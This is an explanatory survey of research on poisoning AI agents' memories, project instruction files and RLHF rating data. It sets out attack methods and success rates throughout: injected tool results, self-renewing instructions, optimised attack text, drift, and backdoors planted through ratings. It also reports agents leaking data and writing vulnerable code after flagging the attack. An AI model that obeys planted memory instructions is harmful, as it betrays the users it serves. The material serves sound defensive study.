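How often a request relates to the planted memory depends on the user, but the benchmark fixes it at one request in two. Kimi's chained end-to-end rate is 66 per cent for related requests and 3 per cent for unrelated ones. If only one in ten of a user's requests were related, the average would be 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 3, or about 9 per cent. The 66 per cent figure still applies to someone who drafts job offers all day, if the planted memory is about job offers.

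The protection also depends on how the system searches. The manager in these tests was a language model that read the stored memories and picked the relevant ones. Search by embeddings, which many products use, always returns a fixed number of nearest entries, even if none is close. In stores of 40 to 60 memories, such a search returned planted tastes and beliefs for 34 to 44 per cent of unrelated requests when it fetched fifteen entries, and for 3 to 6 per cent when it fetched five. But it returned planted action goals at least 98 per cent of the time in either case. Pulipaka and colleagues say this is because instructions about how to handle a task are worded like requests to do one.

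From this they estimate an end-to-end rate of up to 27.5 per cent for unrelated action requests with Gemini and embedding search. That is probably too high, because it combines near-certain retrieval with a use rate of 41.7 per cent, which is based on the dozen cases that the more selective manager had already judged relevant. When every memory was put in Gemini's context window regardless of relevance, Gemini acted on 10.6 per cent of the planted ones, for an end-to-end rate of 7 per cent.

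### One poisoned result, many later tasks

A test with a single later request can't show how long an influence lasts. Yang and colleagues instead had agents work through series of tasks, one per session, and update their memory after each. They built 155 of these series, called trajectories, from the tasks in AgentDojo, an older prompt injection benchmark that covers office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In 93 trajectories, the agent stays in one domain. Another 31 mix all four, and the last 31 repeat the mixed ones after a long history of ordinary conversations. The trajectories contain between 3 and 60 task sessions.

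The attacker adds a piece of text to the result of one tool call, normally in the first session, and does nothing after that. In banking, the aim is to make the agent transfer ten dollars to a particular account, and in travel, to make it recommend a particular hotel. The main experiments used GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from OpenAI, with five open-source memory systems. Mem0 stores extracted facts, and A-MEM stores linked notes. Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta always keeps a small core memory in the model's context and also has searchable archives. Memora links extracted facts to the original record of the session they came from.

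Yang and colleagues used a plain version of the attack text and an optimised one. Another model produced the optimised version by revising the text for each memory system in practice runs, using a description of how that system worked and reports on where earlier versions had failed. The table gives results within a single domain, in per cent, with the plain version before the arrow and the optimised version after it.

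| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.8 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 23.4 → 47.1 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 23.2 → 30.4 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 23.6 → 64.1 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 13.9 → 29.3 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
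| Memora | 97.8 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 23.7 → 32.1 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

The retrieval rate here already includes the runs in which nothing was stored, so the share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate times the use rate. Multiplying by the write rate as well would count the failed writes twice.

Four of the five systems stored at least some of the plain text almost every time, but the share of later tasks affected ranged from under 8 to 21 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what happens between storage and retrieval. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had kept the attacker's text word for word in its record of the session, but its search returns relations between people and things, and the text wasn't among them. Memora's search, by contrast, can find a harmless fact and retrieve the poisoned record too, by following the fact's link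 to the session it came from.

Even when a session retrieved the plain text, the agent followed the instruction only about a quarter of the time, and less often with Mem0. Optimising the text raised that share considerably. With Letta, the use rate rose by forty percentage points and the retrieval rate by seven. With Mem0, optimisation also made the text more likely to survive fact extraction.

With the plain text, the planted instruction affected 15.3 per cent of Letta's tasks and 16.7 per cent of its runs. The closeness of these figures suggests that an instruction that gets into the core memory affects nearly everything the agent does afterwards. In A-MEM, the instruction affected only somewhat more tasks but nearly three times as many runs, so on average it affected a smaller share of the tasks in each affected run.

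A test that stopped after the first session would have made the optimised text look like a weak attack. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed it immediately in 4.3 per cent of runs, but the text affected 30 per cent of runs later on. With Mem0, the figures were 9.7 and 40 per cent. In all five systems, the agent obeyed the plain text immediately more often than it did in any given later task.

The ranking of memory systems also changes with the model. Yang and colleagues took the text optimised against GPT-5.6-Luna and tried it on three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the planted content in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15 per cent of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack affected 5 per cent of later tasks using Letta and 49 per cent using Memora, and 85 per cent of the Memora runs went wrong at least once. Graphiti had the lowest share of affected tasks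 with all four models. Tests with one model therefore can't establish how safe a memory system is, though designs that return less of the original text seem to pass on less of the attack.

### Copies of the planted memory

Planted content retrieved in a later session may be the original entry or something the agent has since derived from it. Yang and colleagues separate the two by comparing the agent's memory before and after the session that contained the poisoned result. They treat the poisoned entries added or changed in that session's memory write as the originals. A later retrieval counts as persistence if it includes an original, and as propagation if it includes a poisoned entry from any later write. Many retrievals include both.

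Planted memories propagate because the agent records what it does. If the agent retrieves and follows a false instruction to email a certain address, it also saves an account of that session to memory. Its next search may return both the instruction and an example of the agent following it. Yang and colleagues think several such entries can make the instruction look like an established practice.

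With the plain text, copies were present in 18 to 40 per cent of the retrievals that contained planted content, depending on the memory system. With the optimised text, the range was 37 to 63 per cent. Use rates were also higher, but that doesn't establish which increase caused the other. Greater compliance certainly leads the agent to make more copies, and those copies may in turn make it more compliant.

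Retrievals of copies without the original were less common, at 17.5 per cent or less. With A-MEM and the optimised text, the original was the only poisoned entry in 37 per cent of the affected retrievals. In the rest, a user who deleted the original at that point would have left at least one copy behind.

A planted memory's influence can also fade without anyone deleting it. In the mixed trajectories, which run for up to 60 sessions, four of the memory systems had a lower share of affected tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten. Letta's share stayed at around 15 per cent throughout, as one would expect of a system that always keeps its core memory in the model's context.

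A planted memory's relevance to the task matters in these longer runs, as it did in Pulipaka and colleagues' study. With Letta, the attack affected 38 per cent of later tasks in its own domain and 6 per cent in the other domains. The agent retrieved the planted content almost as often in both cases, but an instruction about bank transfers, for example, was much less useful when the agent was tidying a calendar.

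### What an established memory changes

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which is generous to the attacker. In the 31 trajectories with a history, the agent first took in about 48 ordinary conversations, some 500 messages in all. The comparison with the same trajectories without a history, in per cent:

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
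|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 → 38.0 | 8.2 → 4.7 | 46.8 → 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 → 5.3 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 25.0 → 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 → 7.9 | 14.3 → 0 | 37.9 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 → 19.4 | 6.4 → 2.6 | 32.3 → 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 → 44.2 | 8.4 → 5.3 | 60.5 → 45.2 |

The agents stored the planted text about as often as before, but it faced more competition for a place in later context windows. For A-MEM and Memora, the use rate hardly changed, so nearly all of the decline came from retrieval. Letta had been the most affected system, measured by tasks, but now the attack never worked on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta moved into its core memory and how it summarised new material. It seems hard to get planted text into a core memory that already has content, although the attack would presumably last if it got in.

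Memora shows why a small rate per task shouldn't reassure anyone. Only 5.32 per cent of later tasks were affected, but 45.16 per cent of runs were affected at least once. Each of the 31 trajectories ran four times, once for each domain's attack, which makes 124 runs with an average of 21 later tasks. If every later task carried the same independent risk p, a run with n of them would go wrong at least once with probability

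1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each later task independently had a 5.32 per cent chance of failure, a run with four later tasks would have a 20 per cent chance of at least one failure, and a run with 59 would have a 96 per cent chance. Averaged over the actual run lengths, the chance is 59 per cent. The observed rate is lower, at 45 per cent, so some runs must have failed repeatedly while others didn't fail at all. That fits the finding that the attack works best on related tasks. The rate per task is more useful to a user who cares about the number of bad transfers, and the rate per run is more useful when a single leaked document would be a disaster.

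In the health-records study by Sunil and colleagues, six legitimate memories suppressed an attack more thoroughly than 48 conversations did for most of MemoryDojo's systems. This may be because two of the six were about the patient under attack, whereas old conversations about other subjects only fill space in memory. A long memory doesn't necessarily protect an agent on a subject it has never dealt with, and an attacker can choose such a subject.

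In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, as in MemoryDojo, existing memories made little difference to whether most models stored a planted one. The exception was Gemini with an external manager, which stored 19 per cent of planted tastes and beliefs when the memory was empty and 39 per cent when it already held something. Pulipaka and colleagues couldn't explain the increase.

### Coding agents and their instruction files

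The memories in these experiments are kept in stores designed for collecting facts. Coding agents often keep theirs in ordinary text files in the project folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. These files contain rules for the project, and the agent treats them much like instructions from the user.

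Gadgil and colleagues tested both agents, with two models each, in the invented workspace of a software engineer. They found it difficult to get an agent to overwrite its own memory files through outside content. But instructions already planted in those files could influence the current session and persist into later ones. The success rate varied considerably with the model, the attacker's aim and the order of the sessions.

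This result is compatible with that of Pulipaka and colleagues, whose template got GPT-5.5 to store 99.8 per cent of planted tastes and beliefs, because the two studies asked the models to do different things. Memory tools are meant for saving facts about the user, so a request to do so doesn't look unusual. Rewriting the file that governs a project is a more serious step, and Gadgil and colleagues think the agents treat these files as more privileged.

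The study's finding about overwriting is also weaker evidence than its other results, because it comes from an initial exploration. The rest of the study doesn't cover how the text gets into the file. The quality of the attack matters a great deal. An older method, which hides the planted memory in a fake user review, achieved 4.2 per cent on GPT-5.5 in the same test where the optimised template achieved 99.8. GPT-5.4's write rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across twenty phrasings of the same request. A few failed attempts therefore show little more than that an attack isn't trivial.

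Gadgil and colleagues start with the planted text already in place, so they assume a write rate of 100 per cent. When a file loads automatically, retrieval is also certain, so their success rate is purely a use rate. The agent reads other files only if it decides to follow a reference, so for those files the success rate combines retrieval and use. They tested each of the attacker's aims in a different file, the one where such an instruction would look most natural, and therefore warn against comparing rates between aims. Their persistence rate measures whether the planted text is still in the file at the end, which differs from the meaning of persistence in MemoryDojo.

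An attacker who can write to the file has much more access than one who controls a web page, but may not need to break in to get it. Developers copy ready-made instruction files from public repositories, and a project may accept changes from contributors. The rate found in one experiment can't be carried over to another setting, partly because the attacker's access and the harness (the software around the model) may both differ. Pulipaka and colleagues ran some models inside setups modelled on other companies' assistants, which differ in how they display documents, describe the memory tool and mark untrusted text. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in the setup modelled on its own maker's product and much less in those modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. Claude still resisted action goals even in the more permissive setups, which suggests that some of its resistance comes from training. Several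 of these setups relied on leaked or reconstructed prompts, so the real products may behave somewhat differently.

For a coding agent, the harm can also be less visible than a stolen file. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) examined whether a malicious project file can make an agent write code that passes its tests but contains a security hole. For each of twelve common types of software weakness, they wrote one file that presented removing safety checks as good engineering practice and another that simply demanded it. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and the open-source agent OpenCode with two other models on 36 programming tasks.

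They also looked at whether the developer would find out about the file. Claude Code mentioned it in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer, while OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which the final message leaves out. Santos de Moura and Güler found that agents that had flagged the file as an attack still went on to write vulnerable code, so a developer could not rely on an agent recognising the trick.

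## How can a small influence grow over many sessions?

A planted memory that misleads an agent in only one task out of twenty can gain influence over many sessions without further effort by the attacker. An agent with memory can write something after every session, so it can save a mistake from one session and use it in the next. Researchers have measured some of the ways this happens, while others are inferred mainly from how agents work.

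### Copying

Suppose the traveller's assistant has stored the planted line that she likes to book through a particular website. In May it books her Oslo flight there and saves a note that the booking went through. Memory now holds two entries that favour the website. The new note is true and comes from the assistant's own work, so it would pass a check for false statements. It would also pass a check for untrusted sources, unless the software had recorded that the planted line led to the booking. In later sessions the note looks like independent confirmation of the planted line, although the assistant used the website only because of that line.

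MemoryDojo counts new entries of this kind and also cases in which the agent rewrites a harmless older entry to include the planted content. A user who deleted everything added since the attack would miss the rewritten entries.

In *Zombie Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues planted an instruction that renews itself in an agent's memory. They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. One was a rolling memory, which keeps the latest text and drops the oldest when it is full. The instruction tells the agent to return to the attacker's web page before it acts, so the agent reads the instruction again and a fresh copy enters memory. In the test, the agent encountered the page during three rounds of tasks and then did 20 rounds of unrelated work. Ordinary planted instructions disappeared when the rolling memory filled up, but the self-renewing one was still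 there in every round. An operator could stop the renewal by blocking the page's address.

The other memory was a searchable store of 3,000 entries. After 300 rounds of exposure, it held about 240 planted copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary instructions, and when the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were planted. That is less than one planted copy per exposure. The attacker also wrapped the instruction in sentences about many common subjects so that unrelated requests would match it. The result therefore shows what happens when an attacker floods a store, and is weak evidence that a single entry would multiply by itself.

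### Skills that grow around a bad step

Suppose a document has led the shop's returns agent to add a step to its script that sends a copy of each return to an outside address. When the agent runs the script, the customer gets a refund and no error appears. The refund would have gone through without the extra step, so the successful run is no evidence that the step is sound. An agent that judges whole procedures by their results will still count the run as evidence. Under Chen and Paracha's scoring rule, with a starting forecast of 0.5 and a weight of 2, eighteen confirmations from satisfied customers would raise the score of the whole script, including the harmful step, to 19/20, or 0.95.

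Later revisions can make the planted step harder to remove. Suppose the outside address replies with a reference number, and the agent later adds a step that prints this number on the return label. Deleting the planted step would then break the label, so anyone repairing the script would have a reason to put it back.

Dash and colleagues infer the risk of entrenchment from the design of agents that refine their own skills. They didn't measure it, because their benchmark doesn't follow a skill through repeated revisions.

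Two papers provide related evidence that bad lessons last. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports that planted records of past experience cause lasting changes in behaviour without a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes its own security rules after observing attacks. Without touching the stored rules, an attacker can use a real attack to make the defence write a rule that blocks such attacks but also persistently stops the system from doing work it should do. The rule would pass a test that used only the original attack. A rule or skill that passes its own test is likely to survive until the next revision, but this does not show that each revision entrenches it further.

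### Harmless records that combine

A company's memory might contain three notes: that there are two servers for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. Each looks routine, but if the address belongs to an attacker, an agent that retrieves all three may send the company's next release there. This example comes from *MemPoison*, a benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) that is separate from Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name.

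The benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked cases. Each case runs twice, once with the planted content and once without, and counts as corrupted if the agent gives the answer the attacker wanted. Gao and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three memory designs, and repeated every run five times. Some cases plant one openly harmful record. Others spread the content over several plausible records, like the notes about the servers. The rest plant a single record that has no effect until a particular occasion, such as the monthly financial report.

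Without planted content, the models gave the right answer 94.4 per cent of the time. The next table shows the percentage of corrupted answers with no defence and with three of the defences the study compared.

| Defence | One openly harmful record | Several plausible records | Record that waits for an occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
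| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Checks at several stages | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check removed about 89 per cent of the corruption from openly harmful records but only 56 per cent of the corruption from records that were harmful only in combination. A note about server speed shows little sign of harm when it is judged on its own. The check still did better than one might expect, perhaps because one of the records usually has to contain the harmful detail. In the example, that detail is the server's address, which a company with a list of its own servers could reject without knowing about the other notes.

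Preferring reliable sources at retrieval hardly helped against a single harmful record, but it cut the corruption from combined records by two thirds. This is probably because the combined attack needs all its pieces at once, so a defence only has to keep one of them out of the context window. Incomplete retrieval was also the attack's main problem in general. With checks before storage switched on, the agent had the pieces in memory but failed to retrieve all of them in 38.6 per cent of the combined cases. When it did retrieve the full set, the records caused the harmful answer in 83.6 per cent of cases.

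To find out which records were responsible, Gao and colleagues removed records from the retrieved set and ran the same request again. Let Δᵢ be the change in the answer after removing record i alone, and Δᵢⱼ the change after removing records i and j together. The interaction between them is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose a change from a harmful answer to a harmless one counts as 1, and no change counts as 0. If the harm needs both records, removing either or both stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the records are copies and either is sufficient to cause the harm, only removing both stops it, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A user can therefore stop a combined attack by finding any one necessary record, but has to find every copy of a memory that has spread.

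The measured interaction for combined records averaged 0.176, which is positive, as the theory predicts, but far from the ideal case. The records in a set therefore probably weren't all equally necessary. Removing the whole set corrected 88.9 per cent of the corrupted answers.

### Slow drift

An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour in steps that are each too small to notice. Suppose an assistant may spend up to 100 euros without asking, and a series of misleading messages leads it to raise that limit by 10 per cent each time. A check that flags any single change above 20 per cent will miss every step, but after ten changes the limit will be 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259 euros. The check fails because it compares each limit only with the previous one. A comparison with the original 100 euros would have flagged the second change, which raised the limit to 121 euros. Memory can drift in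 the same way without an attacker.

A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary compared four types of attack on AI agents with memory, including chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In backdoor triggering, a planted entry stays inactive until a certain condition is met. They used 2,614 simulated trajectories, each a series of steps by an agent. The Regina researcher wrote in The Conversation that slow drift and backdoor triggering could go undetected in tests of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

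The account gives no detection rates for the four types, so it supports the direction of the finding but not its size. A September 2026 report by the Russian technology site iXBT adds that the study appeared in the journal *IEEE Access* and that simulated attacks can't show how common such attacks are in practice.

The risk didn't always rise steadily. In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. A monitor that closed a case when behaviour returned to normal would have stopped watching these trajectories too early.

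Judging a whole trajectory lets a monitor use the order of steps and the distance from the starting point, which it can't get from a single step. For example, looking up a stored fact and sending an email are both routine actions. But in the agents studied in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026), a successful attack had to look up where to send the data before it could send the email, and sessions without a leak rarely contained that sequence. The method requires a log that records memory lookups. In HERMES, which copies its memory into the prompt at the start of each session, there would be no lookup step to detect.

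*DriftGuard* (2026) instead estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour while the agent is running. Any method of this kind has to account for duplicates, since removing one of two equivalent memories doesn't change the behaviour. Judging trajectories also takes time. A monitor has better evidence after more steps, but by then the agent may already have acted, for example by sending an email.

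### Getting from one session to the next

All of this requires the planted content to survive the end of a session. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in 486 cases from online shopping, travel and finance. An agent resembling OpenClaw received the attacker's request in one session. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the memory and files, and opened a new session with an ordinary request.

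On average, the five models stored the attacker's content in 77.4 per cent of attempts. Stored content came back in 86.3 per cent of cases, and content that came back changed the agent's behaviour in 64.6 per cent of cases. The end-to-end rate, meaning the share of all attempts that changed the agent's behaviour, was 41.9 per cent. Models could have similar end-to-end rates for different reasons. In the shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 stored only 37 per cent of the attacks but acted on every one that came back, for an end-to-end rate of 34.6 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3 per cent but acted on 39.6 per cent of those that came back, for an end-to-end rate of 28.4 per cent.

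Content in files that the agent loads at the start of every session always came back, while content that the agent had to search for came back only about half the time. Most of these failures happened because the agent never ran a search. An entry in an always-loaded file can therefore influence the agent, and produce copies, in every session.

False facts had an end-to-end rate of 73.6 per cent, changes to the agent's actions 35.5 per cent, and changes to its preferences only 6.8 per cent. The last figure seems to conflict with the attack by Pulipaka and colleagues, which easily planted tastes and beliefs, but the preference attacks here had to bias a choice for which the agent already had criteria, such as which product to buy. An agent usually has no earlier information to compare with a new fact about a company's address.

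Xie and colleagues also ran four published prompt-injection filters on the attacks. The filters flagged between 0 and 14.8 per cent of the attacks on arrival, and between 0.4 and 36.2 per cent when the stored content returned in the later session. The experiment shows that influence can carry over from one session to a later one, but it did not test whether that influence grows, because it stopped after one later session.

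### When agents or users share a memory

A planted memory that only one user can access has no effect until that user returns to the related subject, and sharing the memory among users shortens the delay. If one request in ten relates to the memory and a user makes one request a day, the chance of a related request on any given day is 10 per cent. With twenty such users sharing the memory, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Each session with a related request may also write a copy of the memory.

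Shared memory also separates the person who let the content in from the person it harms. Yang, He and colleagues describe a support agent that reads a poisoned troubleshooting guide while helping one employee and saves part of it as a procedure. Days later another employee opens an unrelated ticket, and the agent leaks details from that ticket. The second employee never saw the guide and has no reason to suspect it. In the MINJA attack by Dong and colleagues, the attacker was just another user of the shared memory.

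Agents can pass content to each other even if each has its own memory. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) cites an attack called Mind Viruses, in which infected agents persuade others to write a goal into their own memories. Sunil and colleagues cite work by Men and colleagues (2025) in which harmful instructions spread through memory that several agents share. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, content from other agents' messages or from tool results corrupted more answers than content from the user. Gao and colleagues tested only a single transfer, so this doesn't establish how far an instruction would spread through a large group of agents.

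### What holds the growth back

Planted memories can also lose influence, because they compete with ordinary memories for space in the context window and agents may not act on them even after retrieving them. When agents tested by Xie and colleagues retrieved planted content without acting on it, the main reason in 52.7 per cent of cases was that they kept to their existing criteria. This protection may weaken as copies of the planted content accumulate. Sunil and colleagues suspect that agents tend to follow the majority of the examples they retrieve. If so, an attack that honest entries outnumber today could succeed once it has produced enough copies. Sharing a memory among more users increases the number of planted copies, but also the number of honest entries.

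Summaries can drop the planted content altogether. In the *Zombie Agents* experiments, the attack succeeded about 77 per cent of the time when the agent stored its raw history. The rate fell to about 12 per cent when the agent stored written reflections on its experience, and to between 3 and 15 per cent when it stored refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues argue that this is no real defence, because an instruction that survives may look like a rule the agent worked out itself. They are right about the risk, but a fall from 77 to 12 per cent is still large, and it leaves fewer entries to copy. Wang and colleagues found that long trigger phrases were more likely than short ones to change during extraction, which suggests that rewriting most disrupts attacks that need exact wording.

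An attacker can also target the summary itself. iXBT describes a test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock. Instructions hidden in outside content altered the agent's session summaries and so carried over into later sessions.

Expiry removes entries after a set time, while temporal decay gives older entries less weight at retrieval. Sunil and colleagues include decay among their defences. Both work well against an entry that nobody uses, but copying can defeat them. Suppose entries expire after 30 days and the traveller books a flight every three weeks. Each booking through the planted website creates a new note with a new date, so the preference never expires. To prevent this, the software would have to give each copy the date of the entry it came from, which requires a record of provenance. Strict expiry would also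 remove the traveller's real preference for an aisle seat whenever she went a month without flying.

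## Can a few users steer a model through ratings, and what would stop them?

A planted memory affects only the people who use that memory, but ratings can change a model's weights and therefore the answers every user gets. Some developers train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update to GPT-4o and Cursor does for its coding agent. If a developer trains on ratings, an attacker needs only a way to submit them, not access to anyone's memory.

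### From ratings to weights

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. The reward model learns from the choices through the formula

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that half of all people will prefer each. A gap of 1.10 means that 75 per cent will prefer the answer with the higher score. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible.

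The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a simple version, best-of-N, the language model writes N answers to each request and the developer trains it on the highest-scoring one. People don't check most of these answers, so the reward model scores them using whatever it has learned, including its errors.

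Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began, and uses this score in the same formula. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers, which suits chat products, where users usually see one answer at a time.

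### What one user's ratings can plant

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a user can steer a model with only prompts and ratings. The attacker decides what to ask and how to rate the answer, but can't write the answer, edit the training data or interfere with training. This seems very restrictive, because a rating can only reinforce something the model has already said.

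The attacker gets around it by asking the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then giving the false answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The randomness matters because training can't reward an answer the model never gives, and the model learns little from ratings of an answer it was certain to give. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43 per cent of 150 attempts, and two small open models did so in 47 and 68 per cent. In a stronger version, the attacker adds the question other users might ask, so that the model learns to connect the false answer with that question.

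The researchers tried to plant descriptions of invented animals, such as one called a wag, and false financial news, such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500. They also tried to plant a habit of writing code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. In the main experiments, they used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 planted ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. They then asked the model questions as another user would, without the attacker's wording.

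When the model had to choose between two statements about an invented animal, it chose the false one in 65 per cent of cases, up from 5 per cent before training. For the financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The model chose the insecure code in 53 per cent of cases. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Most users don't ask multiple-choice questions, though. When the researchers asked what a wag was or about the financial news, the planted claims didn't appear, even with 2,000 planted ratings out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, the model gave false content in 16 per cent of its answers. The insecure code was much easier to plant. With only 200 planted ratings, it appeared in 60 per cent of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make a model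 favour something it can already do than teach it a new claim. If so, bad habits may be more of a danger for a coding agent than false facts.

Only a small number of planted ratings was needed to steer the model in the multiple-choice tests. For the financial news, 100 had a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed 100 planted ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73 per cent of cases. They think this is because the ordinary ratings were about other subjects and so did little to counteract the planted ones.

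The paper's experiments did not retrain any deployed system. They used GPT-5 only to check that a strong model would make the random choice, and they simulated the rating logs for the small models. The effect on "other users" therefore means that the retrained model answered a neutral question differently. A company might also filter ratings before training on them. The training method matters too. With DPO, the model chose the false statements about invented animals in 11 per cent of multiple-choice cases and gave false content in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but 11 per cent is far below KTO's 65 per cent.

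### Earlier attacks and the share they needed

Earlier studies gave the attacker more control. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is one of the people hired to compare answers. This annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. The aim is to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with harmful requests containing the secret word, while it refuses others as usual.

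The reward model was easy to corrupt. Mislabelling 0.5 per cent of the comparisons cut its accuracy at picking the safer answer from 73.3 to 42.5 per cent when the secret word was present. The language model was harder to corrupt. It acquired the backdoor only when about 5 per cent of the comparisons were false, or 3 per cent if the attack covered a single subject. The attacker can neither write nor label the answers in this last stage of training. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the method is surprisingly robust and that an attack on this scale may be impractical.

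*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considered an attacker who adds comparisons to a public dataset and also writes the preferred answers. The attacker wants the model to mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The study tested 24 combinations of subject, tone and dataset, and counted an attack as successful if the mentions increased during training and appeared in at least 10 per cent of answers. After three rounds of best-of-N training, 18 had succeeded. Favourable mentions were easier to plant and often appeared in more than 95 per cent of answers, whatever the question, which users would probably notice quickly.

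The next table shows amounts that worked, which aren't necessarily the smallest that would.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Planted items | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | Requests and labels | 212 | 0.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, full training | Requests and labels | about 2,100 | 5% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, larger dataset | Answers and labels | 3,500 | 1% |
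| Baumgärtner and colleagues, smaller dataset | Answers and labels | 2,000 | 4.6% |
| Hillel and colleagues, insecure code | Requests and ratings | 200 | 10% |

The studies disagree about whether the share of planted ratings matters more than their number. Rando and Tramèr favour the share. A model they trained for two passes over data with 3 per cent false comparisons saw more planted prompts than one trained for a single pass over data with 5 per cent, but its backdoor was weaker. However, repeating a planted prompt is different from adding a new one. A more direct test would keep the number of planted ratings fixed and add honest ones. Hillel and colleagues varied the two amounts separately and found that success depended mainly on the number of planted ratings.

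### Why the share is the wrong measure

A theoretical result helps explain the disagreement. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse an attacker who can't add comparisons but can reverse the recorded choice in existing ones. They assume DPO training and a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Each comparison pushes the weights in some direction during training, and reversing the recorded choice changes the total push by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights.

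The attacker therefore has to find reversals whose effects add up to the right total. Let g be the push that the honest data would exert on the model the attacker wants, and ‖g‖ its strength. The attacker has to cancel this push, which requires

number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where β is a training setting that determines how much each reversal counts. If the honest data push back twice as hard, the minimum doubles.

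Yang, Xu and Lai also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can work. If each reversal has an effect of at most 1, then 100 reversals can have a combined effect of up to 100 when their effects all point the same way, but at most 10 (the square root of 100) when the effects are at right angles to each other. Reversing comparisons that bear on the same point is therefore much more effective than reversing unrelated ones.

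In principle, a developer could use these conditions to prove that a dataset is safe against a particular attack, but this defence is still mainly theoretical. The researchers tested their attack methods on at most 401 real comparisons and constructed the targets so that a successful attack was known to exist. In more complex models, the effect of a reversal generally changes with the weights.

They also cite an earlier theoretical result that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The apparent conflict with *LLM Hypnosis* may come from the attackers' different goals. Forcing the whole model towards a chosen target can mean working against much of the honest data. An attacker who wants to change one answer may only have to outweigh the few honest comparisons that bear on it.

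Suppose users have compared two answers to an obscure question, such as the year a village bridge was built. Three preferred the true answer and one preferred the false answer. The score gap that best fits these votes is the logarithm of their ratio, ln 3 = 1.10, from which the formula predicts that 75 per cent of people will prefer the true answer. If an attacker adds ten votes for the false answer, the count becomes 3 to 11, the gap falls to ln(3/11) = −1.30, and the reward model's prediction falls to 21 per cent.

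If the developer has a million votes, these ten are 0.001 per cent of the total but 71 per cent of the votes about the bridge. On a popular question with 3,000 honest votes for the true answer and 1,000 for the false one, the same ten votes would narrow the gap only from 1.10 to 1.09.

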